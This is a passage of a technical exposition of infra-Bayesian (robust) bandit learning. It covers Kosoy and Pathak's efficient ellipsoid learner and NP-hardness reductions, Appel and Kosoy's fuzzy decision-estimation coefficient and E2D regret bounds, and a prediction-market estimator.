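A small change to the ordinary linear bandit illustrates Kosoy's warning about inequality hypotheses when the learner sees only its reward. Suppose arms and hypotheses are unit vectors in D dimensions, and under hypothesis z the mean reward of arm a is *at least* a·z, rather than equal to a·z as in the ordinary linear bandit. The maximin value is 1, attained by the arm a = z. Nature gives a reward of 1 − δ on every arm for which a·z ≤ 1 − δ. The learner loses δ per round on these arms and finds out only that z is not close to the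 ones it has tried, so this is the same search for a cap, with the same exponent. With equality, regret of order D√T is achievable, because each reward is a noisy measurement of one component of z.

Recording more than the reward does not always help. It did not in the first example, where the learner saw the full outcome vector. The benefit depends on whether nature can cause a loss without producing evidence against the hypothesis that led the learner to choose the arm.

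### What counts as a fast learner

These lower bounds hold no matter how fast the learner computes. IUCB's upper bound assumes that the learner can always find the remaining hypothesis with the highest maximin value, which may take far too long in practice. In *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy wrote that no computationally efficient algorithm existed for the robust version, and guessed that this was only because nobody had worked on the problem yet.

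Kosoy and Pathak define efficiency for a family of problems. The learner receives a description of the problem (the dimensions, the sets of arms and outcomes, the reward function and so on) and must choose each arm in time polynomial in T and in the length of that description. Its regret must be at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in the length of the description, for some fixed α > 0.

Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too weak, because a slow algorithm could meet that requirement by postponing each long calculation until enough rounds had passed for its running time to count as polynomial in the number of rounds. The lower limit on S also matters, because the regret bounds contain 1/S. Kosoy and Pathak make the description at least as long as 1/S, so a polynomial bound may depend polynomially on 1/S.

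### The special case with a fast learner

In the case that Kosoy and Pathak solve, the arms form a Euclidean ball and so do the outcomes. The reward is linear, r(a,y) = g·a + b·y, with known vectors g and b. Each hypothesis consists of matrices P and Q and a vector d, and it says that the expected outcome y on arm a satisfies

$$Py + Qa + d = 0.$$

P is the same for every arm, so changing the arm shifts the plane of permitted outcomes without tilting it. The class contains every hypothesis of this form that permits at least one outcome for each arm and has a sine of at least S.

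The case includes ordinary linear bandits with a ball of arms, so no learner can have worst-case regret below order √T. It excludes both motivating examples from Kosoy's earlier work. In the traffic example, the outcomes form a cube, and the reward multiplies trip counts by functions of the light settings. In the medical example, the outcomes form a simplex.

The learner describes each round by the vector w = (1, a, y), which has q coordinates, one more than the dimensions of arms and outcomes together. The true hypothesis confines the vectors (1, a, m), where m is the expected outcome, to a fixed linear subspace. Without noise, the learner could collect the vectors it has seen and treat their span as the part of the subspace that it knows. Noise would soon make that span fill the whole space, so the learner keeps an ellipsoid instead. A positive-definite matrix V defines the ellipsoid:

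$$E_V = \{w : p_V(w) \le 1\}, \qquad p_V(w) = w^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} w.$$

The ellipsoid represents the expected outcomes that the learner currently considers possible. It is long in directions for which the learner has evidence and short in the others. This learner starts by treating almost nothing as possible and enlarges the ellipsoid when it observes something unexpected, whereas IUCB starts with every hypothesis and discards some as data arrive. Both are optimistic, because an adversary with fewer options can do less harm.

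The simpler version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds and starts with a ball of radius 1/√n:

1. If some arm has no outcome y for which (1, a, y) lies in the ellipsoid, the learner plays such an arm for the whole block.
2. Otherwise, the learner finds the worst reward of each arm over the outcomes in the ellipsoid, and plays the arm for which this is highest.
3. At the end of the block, the learner averages the outcomes. If the vector w̄ for this average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner adds w̄w̄ᵀ to V, which stretches the ellipsoid just enough to contain w̄.

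Each update more than doubles the determinant of V, so the learner makes at most about q(4 + 2 log₂ n) updates. A block that ends in an update can add as much as n times the range of the reward to the regret. If a block ends without an update, the learner had considered its average outcome possible, so it earned at least what it expected. That expectation can exceed what is achievable, which adds no regret. It can also fall short by about 1/√n, because noise may have stretched the ellipsoid that far beyond the true subspace, so the block can add about √n to the regret.

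With T/n blocks, regret is of order n + T/√n, up to logarithms. The best choice is n = T^(2/3), which gives regret of Õ(T^(2/3)). Over a million rounds, that means 100 blocks of 10,000 rounds each.

### From T^(2/3) to √T

The fixed block length wastes rounds. If the first few outcomes are already far outside the ellipsoid, the learner has no reason to keep playing the same arm until the block ends. Kosoy and Pathak therefore replace the sharp boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty. The score of an arm becomes

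$$U(a) = \min_{y}\,\big[r(a,y) + \lambda\, p_V(1,a,y)\big],$$

where y ranges over the whole outcome ball, and the learner plays the arm with the highest score. Nature may now produce any outcome in the calculation, but implausible outcomes carry a penalty that makes them count as less bad.

The score leads to a limit on regret that the learner can monitor as it plays. With high probability, the chosen arm satisfies

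$$\max f^M - r(a,y) \ \le\ \lambda\, p_V(1,a,y) + \tilde O(1/\lambda)$$

for every outcome y. After n rounds of a block, the regret of that block is therefore at most λn·p_V(1, a, ȳ), up to a remainder of order n/λ. The learner ends the block as soon as n·p_V(1, a, ȳ) reaches 1. It then adds n·w̄w̄ᵀ to V, so that averages over many rounds, which contain less noise, count for more. A big surprise ends a block within a few rounds, while an arm that behaves as expected can stay in use for the rest of the game.

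Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of V, so the number of blocks is only logarithmic in T. Each block costs at most 4λ, and the remainders add up to about T/λ over the whole game. Setting λ to about √T balances the two and gives

$$\mathrm{regret} \le \tilde O\Big(\big[\,q + (1+1/S)^2\,\|b\|^2\, q\, d_Y\,\big]\sqrt{T}\Big),$$

where d_Y is the dimension of the outcomes and the units make both balls have radius 1. (A further term, of order 1/T, is negligible.) The learner needs to know T but not S.

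This bound depends less on the dimensions than IUCB's does. P, Q and d together have D_Z = q·D_W entries. With ten-dimensional arms and outcomes and five equations, D_Z² is about 11,000, while q·d_Y is 210. IUCB's bound also multiplies D_Z² by R and a power of D_W. But this bound grows quadratically in 1/S, while IUCB's grows linearly.

The constants are still large. With these dimensions, S = 1, and a reward equal to one coordinate of the outcome, the explicit version of the bound falls below the trivial limit on regret only after more than 200 trillion rounds. The theorem establishes a rate and a polynomial running time, but it doesn't establish whether the algorithm does well over realistic horizons. An experiment could answer that.

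Kosoy and Pathak report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, improved the bound from T^(2/3) to √T after they gave it their notes. AI models also drafted the appendix proofs, which the two authors revised over several rounds.

### Why balls make the calculation easy

The remaining difficulty is finding the arm a with the highest score. Each score is a minimum over outcomes, so this is a max-min problem. A standard duality argument turns the inner minimum into a maximum over an auxiliary vector z, leaving a single maximisation over a and z. This problem is not concave because its objective contains a product of a and z, and such problems are hard in general.

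The problem is tractable because the two sets are Euclidean balls, and a single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any dimension. The problem therefore has six quadratic constraints in the √T version and nine in the T^(2/3) version, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Kosoy and Pathak apply a theorem by Bienstock (2016), which says that such problems can be solved to any accuracy ε in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them describes a bounded ellipsoid. The time depends on ε only through log(1/ε), so the learner can make the error small enough to add at most 1 to its regret over the whole game.

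### Small changes that make it hard

Kosoy and Pathak then change one part of the problem at a time. Their hardness proofs start from two problems about graphs, which are sets of points ("vertices") with links ("edges") between some of them. MAX-CUT is the problem of deciding whether one can split the vertices into two groups so that at least k edges run between the groups. CLIQUE is the problem of deciding whether some k vertices all have edges to one another. Both are NP-complete, and most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves either.

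| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Affine, with fixed P | Polynomial time, Õ(√T) regret |
| Simplex | Ball | Affine, with fixed P | Polynomial time, Õ(√(dT)) regret for arms of dimension d |
| Ball | Simplex | Affine, with fixed P | NP-hard, from MAX-CUT |
| Polytope | Ball | Affine, with fixed P | NP-hard, from MAX-CUT |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | NP-hard, from CLIQUE |
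| Sets of k vertices | Polytope | Linear in the outcome | NP-hard from CLIQUE, though planning is easy |

A simplex of arms is easy because only its d + 1 corners matter. The learner can treat each corner as a separate arm and run Exp3.

In three of the hard cases, planning is hard, meaning that it is hard to find the best arm even when the hypothesis is known. An efficient learner would also give an efficient planner. One can simulate the learner, answer each arm it plays with the worst outcome the hypothesis permits, and then pick one of the played arms at random. If the learner has low regret, most of these arms are nearly optimal. An efficient learner for any of these cases would therefore solve MAX-CUT or CLIQUE efficiently. A randomised learner would imply that NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability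 of error, and a deterministic learner would imply P = NP.

**Simplex of outcomes.** An arm assigns a flow to each edge of a graph, and the flows form a vector of length at most 1. The outcome contains two non-negative numbers for each vertex. The hypothesis fixes the difference between the two at a constant γ times the net flow into the vertex, and the reward is the sum of all the numbers. The reward is lowest when one number of each pair is zero, so an arm guarantees γ times the sum of the absolute net flows. Choosing the sign of each net flow splits the vertices into two groups, and the best guarantee is 2γ times the square root of the size of the largest cut.

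**Polytope of arms.** The outcomes again form a ball, and the arms form a cube with one coordinate, between −1 and 1, for each vertex of the graph. For each edge, the hypothesis fixes one outcome coordinate in proportion to the difference between the coordinates of the edge's two vertices. The reward is one further outcome coordinate, which the hypothesis leaves free. Because the outcome must stay in the ball, larger fixed coordinates limit how negative nature can make the reward. The learner therefore wants to maximise the sum of squared differences across the edges. Some corner of the cube always attains this maximum, and each corner divides the vertices into two groups. A cube with n coordinates can be described by 2n inequalities but has 2ⁿ corners.

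**Trilinear constraints.** Both sets are balls here, but the arm can tilt the plane of permitted outcomes as well as shift it. The constraint equations can be chained, so that one sets an outcome coordinate proportional to an arm coordinate, the next multiplies this by another arm coordinate, and a third multiplies the result by another. The reward is linear in the outcome but becomes a cubic polynomial in ratios of the arm's coordinates. Kosoy and Pathak choose a polynomial whose maximum determines the size of the graph's largest clique.

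The trilinear result bears most directly on the guess in *linear infra bayesian bandits*, because its constraints belong to the class for which Kosoy proved the √T bound. The guess was right about a significant special case. But unless NP is contained in BPP, no efficient algorithm covers that whole class, so the guess was wrong about the general problem.

### Enough data, too little time

In the trilinear construction there is nothing to learn. The hypotheses correspond to the numbers between 1 and 2, but they all allow the same outcomes, and each arm has only one possible expected outcome. S is above 0.88, so near-tangency doesn't cause the difficulty. A learner with unlimited computing time would work out the best arm before the first round and have no regret, but a fast learner cannot do this for every graph, however many rounds it plays, unless NP is contained in BPP.

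The last row of the table shows that giving the learner a planning oracle, a subroutine that instantly returns the best arm for any hypothesis, is not enough to separate the two difficulties. In Kosoy and Pathak's construction, each arm and each hypothesis is a set of k vertices out of n. An outcome assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of vertices. If the true hypothesis is the set U, every pair inside U gets the number 1, and nature chooses the other numbers freely. The reward for playing a set A is the average number over the pairs inside A. Planning is trivial, because the best response to U is to play U.

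Suppose nature picks a graph that contains a k-clique and, on every round, assigns 1 to the pairs joined by an edge and 0 to the rest. This behaviour is consistent with every k-clique in the graph. The learner gets the full reward of 1 only if it plays one of these cliques, so it must find one to achieve low regret. It sees the whole graph after one round, so later rounds add no information.

If computing time is unlimited, a learner can keep its total regret bounded here, whatever nature does. It lists every pair that has ever received less than 1, and on each round it plays a set of k vertices that contains no listed pair. Such a set always exists, because the true set U is one. Each pair can lower the reward only once, because the learner never plays it again, and the reduction is at most 2/(k(k−1)). Total regret is therefore at most n(n−1)/(k(k−1)) over any number of rounds, which is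 110 for n = 100 and k = 10. But finding such a set means finding a k-clique among the unlisted pairs, which is the NP-complete problem itself.

More rounds don't help in the clique example, where the difficulty is computational. In the halfspace example, the learner can identify the optimistic arms at once (any arm in a part of the surface it has not yet searched), but a faster computer doesn't help because the outcomes do not contain the information it needs.

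The hardness results concern the worst case over families of problems whose dimension grows. They don't show that a particular problem with a few dimensions is hard, or that practical solvers fail on typical problems. But they limit the kind of theorem one can hope to prove. Kosoy and Pathak ask which natural oracles, in addition to planning, would guarantee an efficient learner. They also ask whether their ellipsoid method extends to the general classes that Appel and Kosoy studied. The known regret bounds for those classes don't cover computing time.

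## A general theory: how hard a hypothesis class is to learn

IUCB and the ellipsoid method need hypotheses that are linear equations. For other classes, those results don't show whether a learner can learn, or how fast. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021), Foster, Kakade and colleagues proposed a general measure of difficulty for classical hypotheses, the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC). They compared the DEC to the VC dimension, which determines how many labelled examples a learner needs to choose well from a class of classifiers. Appel and Kosoy extended the DEC to credal sets. Both theories also cover reinforcement learning, because a whole episode can count as one round, with the policy for that episode as the action.

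### Earn well or learn something

The idea behind the DEC is that, for every hypothesis in the class, a good choice of action should either earn nearly as much as the best action under that hypothesis or produce outcomes that help show whether the hypothesis is true.

This requires a measure of how much an outcome helps. The theory uses the Hellinger distance between two distributions μ and ν, which for finitely many outcomes satisfies

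$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu) = \frac12\sum_o\big(\sqrt{\mu(o)}-\sqrt{\nu(o)}\big)^2 = 1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. (Foster and co-authors leave out the factor ½, so their constants differ.) For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, the squared distance is about 0.005. A learner needs on the order of 1/D_H² outcomes to tell two distributions apart, or about 200 flips for these coins.

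The Hellinger distance accounts for information that a comparison of mean rewards can miss. Foster and colleagues give an example in which the last digits of the best arm's reward encode that arm's index. These digits barely change the mean, but a learner that reads them can identify the best arm after pulling it once, so its regret is at most of order K for K arms, however long the game lasts.

The version of the DEC closest to Appel and Kosoy's comes from Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*. Let 𝓗 be the class of hypotheses, let M̄ be the learner's current estimate of how outcomes depend on actions, and let ε be a small positive number. The constrained DEC is

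$$\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big\{\max f^M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[f^M(a)]\ \Big|\ \mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a),M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

This is the value of a game in which the learner picks a distribution p over actions, and an opponent then picks the hypothesis under which p does worst. The opponent may only pick hypotheses whose outcomes under p would look almost the same as those of M̄, which Appel and Kosoy call "near-mimics" of M̄. The learner doesn't need to worry about the others, because playing p would soon produce evidence that distinguishes them from M̄.

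For example, suppose there are K arms, and under M̄ each wins half the time. Hypothesis M_i is the same, except that arm i wins with probability ½ + Δ. Only pulls of arm i can distinguish M_i from M̄, and the squared distance on that arm is about Δ²/2. However the learner divides its pulls, some arm gets at most 1/K of them. The hypothesis that favours this arm is a near-mimic as long as Δ²/(2K) is at most ε². If that hypothesis is true, the learner loses Δ whenever it pulls another arm, which is at least a fraction 1 − 1/K of the time. The DEC is therefore at least about ε√(2K)(1 − 1/K). With 10 arms and ε² = 1/1,000, Δ can be about 0.14, and the expected loss is then about 0.13 per round. If the learner could see whether every arm would have won, each round would test every hypothesis, and the factor √K would disappear.

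In the classical theory, worst-case regret is at least of order T times the DEC at ε ≈ 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors and under mild conditions. For a K-armed bandit, this gives √(KT). Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order T times the DEC at the larger radius √(Est/T). Est measures how hard it is to estimate the true hypothesis, and for a finite class it is at most the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

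The difference between the two radii matters, for example, in linear bandits of dimension d, where the lower bound from the DEC is √(dT) but the minimax regret is of order d√T. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) attributes this gap to the lower bound's proof, which compares only two hypotheses at a time and so doesn't capture the regret incurred while finding the true one among many.

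### Which adversary

The classical DEC applies when nature draws every outcome from one fixed model. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022) lets nature pick a different model from the class on every round and measures regret against the best fixed decision in hindsight. Regret then depends on the DEC of the class's convex hull, which contains all mixtures of its models. The classes for ordinary multi-armed and linear bandits are already convex, so taking the hull doesn't change their DEC, but it can raise the DEC of other classes considerably.

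*Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) is closer to Appel and Kosoy's setting. In its setting, nature commits to one set at the start and then chooses freely from that set on each round. But each element of the set pairs a model with a comparison policy, so the learner competes with a policy rather than a maximin value. Appel and Kosoy keep the maximin benchmark, which requires three changes to the constrained DEC.

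### When one set can mimic another

The Hellinger distance compares two distributions, so the theory needs a way to compare two credal sets. Appel and Kosoy define the distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ as

$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu).$$

D_H(Ψ → Φ) is the largest distance from any member of Ψ to its nearest member of Φ. Suppose Ψ contains the coins whose probability of heads is from 0.5 to 0.6, and Φ contains those from 0.4 to 0.8. Every coin in Ψ is also in Φ, so D_H(Ψ → Φ) = 0. The coin in Φ farthest from Ψ has probability 0.8, and the nearest coin in Ψ has probability 0.6, so D_H(Φ → Ψ) ≈ 0.16.

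The DEC measures distance from the estimate to the hypothesis. If the estimate is Ψ and the hypothesis is Φ, nature can behave exactly as Ψ predicts while still satisfying Φ, so no amount of data that fits Ψ would count against Φ.

### Regret against the current estimate

The constrained DEC uses f^M(a) as the learner's expected reward, which for a credal set is the reward that action a guarantees under M. The actual expected reward may be higher, so the constrained DEC can overstate the learner's regret.

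The learner doesn't know what nature will actually pay, so Appel and Kosoy use the estimate's prediction instead. The regret term becomes

$$\max f^M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big].$$

This understates regret if the estimate predicts rewards that are too high, so the final regret bound needs a separate term for that error.

### A soft cutoff

In the constrained DEC, a hypothesis slightly outside the limit ε² doesn't count at all. Appel and Kosoy could not adapt the corresponding classical algorithm to credal sets, mainly because they could not bound the regret against hypotheses beyond this cutoff. Their "fuzzy" DEC lets the opponent put weights on hypotheses:

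$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{\mu}\Big\{\mathbb E_{M,a\sim\mu,p}\big[\max f^M-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\ \Big|\ \mathbb E_{M,a\sim\mu,p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The weights μ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. The expectations are weighted sums, so they shrink when the total weight is below 1. A hypothesis at an expected squared distance of 2ε² can have a weight of ½, and half its regret then counts. At a distance of 10ε², a tenth of it counts. It follows that if p attains the minimum, then for every hypothesis M,

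$$\max f^M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\le\max\left(1,\frac{\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]}{\varepsilon^2}\right)\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M).$$

So the regret against a distant hypothesis may be larger, but only in proportion to the evidence that the learner expects to collect.

A variant of the example with a safe and an uncertain arm shows the effect. The safe arm always pays 0.5, and the uncertain arm pays 1 or 0. Hypothesis M₀ places no constraint on the uncertain arm, while under M₁ it pays 1 with probability at least 0.7. The learner estimates this probability at 0.4. For the uncertain arm, the squared distance from the estimate to M₁ is about 0.047, and the distance to M₀ is zero.

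Suppose the learner plays the uncertain arm with probability q. By its own estimate, it gives up 0.1q per round relative to the safe arm. If M₁ is true, its shortfall is 0.2 + 0.1q, because the maximin value is 0.7. With ε² = 0.0001, the opponent can give M₁ a weight of about 0.0021/q, and the value of the game is about

$$0.1q+\frac{0.00043}{q}.$$

This is lowest at q ≈ 0.066, where it is about 0.013. The learner should therefore play the worse-looking arm on about one round in fifteen. With a hard cutoff, the learner could make M₁ irrelevant by playing that arm on only 0.22% of rounds. The value of the game would then be about 0.0002, although the learner's shortfall under M₁ would still be 0.2 per round.

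### A price for information

The 2021 version of the DEC, now known as the offset DEC, has no limit ε. It subtracts a credit for information from the regret. Appel and Kosoy's version of it is

$$\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_p\max_{M\in\mathcal H}\Big(\max f^M-\mathbb E_{a\sim p}[f^{\bar M}(a)]-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a\sim p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big),$$

where γ is the amount of reward that one unit of squared Hellinger distance is worth. If the class is compact, the fuzzy DEC equals the offset DEC at the best price, plus the value of the permitted distance:

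$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H,\bar M)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big(\max\big(\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(\mathcal H,\bar M),\,0\big)+\gamma\varepsilon^2\Big).$$

In the two-armed example, the best price is about 66, which gives the same value of 0.013.

Foster and colleagues show that the classical constrained DEC is never larger than the corresponding formula, but it can be smaller. The two are equal in the fuzzy version because the opponent's payoff and constraint are linear in the weights, so a standard minimax theorem applies.

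In the formulas below, the fuzzy DEC of a class, when written without an estimate, is its largest value over all possible estimates. To find this maximum, it is enough to consider estimates with a single distribution per action. If an estimate contains a set, replacing the set with its member of lowest expected reward leaves the regret term unchanged and can only bring the estimate closer to each hypothesis, so the DEC cannot fall.

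### From estimates to decisions

Estimations-to-Decisions (E2D) is the algorithm that turns the DEC into a regret bound. It relies on a separate estimator, which predicts the distribution of outcomes for every action from the data so far. Two bounds describe the estimator's quality, and each may fail with probability at most δ. The inaccuracy bound β limits the squared Hellinger distance from the estimates to any true hypothesis, averaged over the learner's choice of action and summed over all rounds. The optimism bound α limits the total amount by which the estimator overestimates the learner's expected reward.

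Appel and Kosoy's version of E2D repeats four steps, with ε² = β/T:

1. The estimator produces an estimate M̂ from the history.
2. The learner computes the distribution p that attains the minimum in the fuzzy DEC for M̂, using only the hypotheses it has not yet rejected.
3. The learner draws an action from p and observes the outcome.
4. The learner rejects every hypothesis whose total distance from the estimates so far exceeds β.

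Their Theorem 1 says that for every hypothesis M in the class,

$$\mathrm{REG}(\mathrm{E2D},M,T)\le 2T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

The proof splits the regret on each round into two parts. The first is the difference between the maximin value and the reward the estimate predicts. The second is the difference between that prediction and the reward nature gives on average. The second part adds up to at most α.

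For the first part, let d_t be the expected squared distance from the estimate to M on round t. The inequality for the soft cutoff limits the shortfall on that round to max(1, d_t/ε²) times the DEC, which is at most (1 + d_t/ε²) times the DEC. Over T rounds, the 1s add up to T. The distances add up to at most β, and β/ε² = T, so the d_t/ε² terms add at most another T, which gives the factor 2T.

The last term accounts for failures of the estimator's two guarantees. Each can fail with probability δ, and a failure adds at most T to the regret because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Setting δ = 1/√T makes this term 2√T.

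The algorithm requires the horizon T as an input, but if T is unknown, the learner can restart the algorithm with a longer horizon each time the current one runs out. The theorem also allows measures of inaccuracy other than the Hellinger distance, and Appel and Kosoy use this flexibility for robust Markov decision processes.

### Accurate but too optimistic

The classical bound has no separate term α because an accurate estimate can't be far wrong about rewards. When M assigns a single distribution to each action, nature has to use that distribution. With rewards between 0 and 1, two distributions at Hellinger distance D_H have expected rewards that differ by at most √2·D_H. If the squared distances add up to at most β over T rounds, the total error in the predicted rewards, and therefore the total optimism, is at most √(2Tβ).

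This fails for credal sets. In Appel and Kosoy's example, the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some arm. The arm's actual reward is 0.8 every time, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction lies inside the credal set, so its inaccuracy relative to the hypothesis is zero. But it is 0.1 too high on every pull, which adds up to 100 over 1,000 pulls.

Nature can also exploit a learner that predicts the average of past outcomes. Suppose the arm's payoff is 1 for the first 500 rounds and 0.7 for the next 500. The average falls slowly after the change, so over the second half the predictions exceed the actual payoffs by a total of about 104. If nature always makes the change halfway through, this total grows in proportion to T.

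Underestimates are harmless here because they make α smaller, so the estimator only has to avoid persistent overestimates. For finite classes, Appel and Kosoy achieve this with a prediction market that keeps α of order √T and β of order ln(|𝓗|/δ).

### A weaker lower bound

A large DEC also implies high regret for every learner, though Appel and Kosoy's lower bound is weaker than the classical one. Their Proposition 3 concerns classes whose fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than ε^p as ε goes to 0, for some p between 0 and 1. In that case, every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

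$$T\cdot\mathrm{dec}^f_{\eta}(\mathcal H),\qquad \eta=\left(\frac1{\sqrt{T\ln T}}\right)^{1/(1-p)}.$$

The radius η is smaller than the classical 1/√T, and the DEC is smaller at a smaller radius.

In the proof, nature uses a simple stationary strategy. Let M̄ be the estimate for which the DEC is largest. If the true hypothesis is M, nature always responds to action a with the distribution in M(a) closest to M̄(a), regardless of the history. The learner then sees almost the same data under many hypotheses, and some of these have maximin values well above what the learner earns.

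The bound is weak because the proof needs M and M̄ to give the history almost the same distribution. At radius η, the probability of any event in the history differs between M and M̄ by at most about η√(200 T ln T). The proof subtracts a term of this size from the DEC, so it works only if the DEC is much larger than η√(T ln T). A DEC proportional to η never satisfies this. The classical proof needs only a constant chance that the learner confuses two hypotheses, so it can use a radius of about 1/√T.

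The table compares the exponents when estimation adds at most logarithmic factors. The lower-bound entries omit logarithmic factors and an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

| Fuzzy DEC shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | does not apply |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |
| ε^(1/10) | T^(19/20) | T^(17/18) |

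Appel and Kosoy discuss the first three rows, and the last row follows from the same formulas. In the classical theory, a constrained DEC of any of these orders gives a lower bound with the same exponent as the upper bound.

The search for a cap on a ball, from the previous section, suggests that the new lower bound is loose in at least some cases. Suppose the estimate is that each arm a always produces the outcome y = a. Every halfspace hypothesis is consistent with this, except on arms inside its cap. A cap of depth δ covers a fraction of the surface of order δ^((D−1)/2), so however the learner chooses its arms, some cap gets at most about that share of the plays. The fuzzy DEC is therefore at least of order ε^(4/(D−1)). For D = 10, Proposition 3 then gives a lower bound of about T^0.60, while the direct argument gave T^0.78.

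### What the bounds characterise

Appel and Kosoy combine two corollaries to conclude that their bounds, though not tight, "fully characterize power-law learnability". They call a class learnable if some algorithm, which may depend on T, has worst-case regret of at most a constant times T^p for some p < 1.

Corollary 1 gives a sufficient condition. The fuzzy DEC must shrink at least as fast as some positive power of ε. There must also be an estimator for which α and β both grow more slowly than T by a power, when δ is a negative power of T. If the DEC shrinks like ε^p, β grows like T^s, α like T^r, and δ = T^(−q), then E2D's regret is at most of order T to the power

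$$\max\Big(1-\frac{p(1-s)}{2},\ r,\ 1-q\Big).$$

Corollary 2 shows that if the DEC shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, then for every q < 1 and every learner, worst-case regret eventually exceeds any constant multiple of T^q. This result requires no assumption about estimation.

"Fully" therefore holds only for classes that some estimator can handle. A class can be learnable even without a good estimator. If there is only one action, for example, every learner has zero regret, even if the outcomes are too varied for any estimator to predict. A DEC that alternated between fast and slow decay as ε shrank could also, in principle, satisfy neither condition.

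The definition is also stricter than requiring the average shortfall to go to zero. A class whose best achievable regret is of order T/ln T would meet that requirement but still count as unlearnable. For a learnable class, the theory doesn't always identify the best exponent. If the DEC shrinks like ε^(1/2), the best exponent could be anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4.

### Linear bandits again

For linear imprecise bandits, the DEC shrinks almost in proportion to ε. Appel and Kosoy's Theorem 3 says that for ε < 1/e²,

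$$\mathrm{dec}^f_\varepsilon(\mathcal H)\le16\Big(\frac1S+1\Big)R\sqrt{D_W D_Z}\;\varepsilon\ln\frac1\varepsilon.$$

They also show that a suitable estimator has β of order D_Z ln T and α of order √(T ln T). The radius ε = √(β/T) is then about √(D_Z/T), up to logarithms. Putting this into Theorem 1 gives

$$\mathrm{REG}=\tilde O\Big(D_Z\Big(\frac1S+1\Big)R\sqrt{D_W T}\Big).$$

In the new bound, one factor of √D_Z comes from the DEC and the other from estimation. The DEC lower bound for ordinary linear bandits lacks the estimation factor. But regret of order D_Z√T is unavoidable even for ordinary linear bandits, so the new bound has the best possible dependence on D_Z, up to logarithmic factors.

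IUCB's bound contains D_Z² instead. The power of D_W is also lower here than in Kosoy's bound, where it is 5/6. Appel and Kosoy don't present this as an improvement, because they quote the earlier result with √D_W. They state their result for finite sets of actions and outcomes, but the sizes of these sets don't appear in the bound.

In the medical example, D_Z = 10, D_W = 5, S = 1 and R ≤ 12, so the coefficient of √T is about 540 for rewards between 0 and 1. IUCB's coefficient was roughly 4,600 for rewards with a range of 2, which is about 2,300 on the same scale. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound drops below the trivial limit of T after about 290,000 months, and IUCB's bound after about 5.3 million. With the explicit constants from the theorems, the figure rises to over a trillion months, so the new bound improves the rate but is not a useful guarantee for a patient.

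Appel and Kosoy do not address computing time. Each round, E2D must solve a minimax problem over all the hypotheses it has not rejected, and the estimator must compare its predictions with the whole class. The hardness results for linear bandits make an efficient version for the whole class unlikely.

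## Estimating a set of distributions from adversarial data

The E2D algorithm needs an estimator whose predictions stay close to every true hypothesis (the inaccuracy bound β) and don't repeatedly overestimate rewards (the optimism bound α). Because nature may change its distribution from round to round, the data may never settle on a single distribution that the estimator could learn.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a bit sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits follow no known rule. A forecaster may never learn to predict those other bits, but it should learn that each one will be followed by a copy. This example fits the repeated game if each pair of bits is treated as one outcome. The "copy" hypothesis then allows every distribution that gives the pairs 01 and 10 zero probability. An estimate is accurate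 relative to this hypothesis if it gives 01 and 10 almost no probability, however it divides the rest between 00 and 11.

For finite hypothesis classes, Appel and Kosoy achieve this with the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE), which simulates a prediction market. In a real prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and a contract's price serves as the event's probability. In RUE, the bettors and their money are numbers that the algorithm updates.

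### The bettors and the prices

The market has these bettors:

- Each hypothesis has one bettor, who profits in the long run if the hypothesis is true and the predictions violate it.
- A pessimistic bettor profits when rewards turn out lower than predicted.
- A uniform bettor treats all outcomes as equally likely. It holds a tiny share of the money and is there only to keep every price above zero.

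The total wealth is 1. The pessimist starts with almost half of it, and the hypotheses' bettors share the other half equally, so each starts with 1/(2|𝓗|).

Let w_B be the current wealth of bettor B, and M_B the corresponding hypothesis. For each action a, RUE predicts the distribution ν that minimises

$$\sum_{B\ne\text{pessimist}}2\,w_B\,D_H^2\big(\nu\to M_B(a)\big)\;+\;\kappa\,w_{\text{pessimist}}\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\nu}[r(a,o)],\qquad \kappa=\min\Big(\tfrac12,\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln2}{T}}\Big).$$

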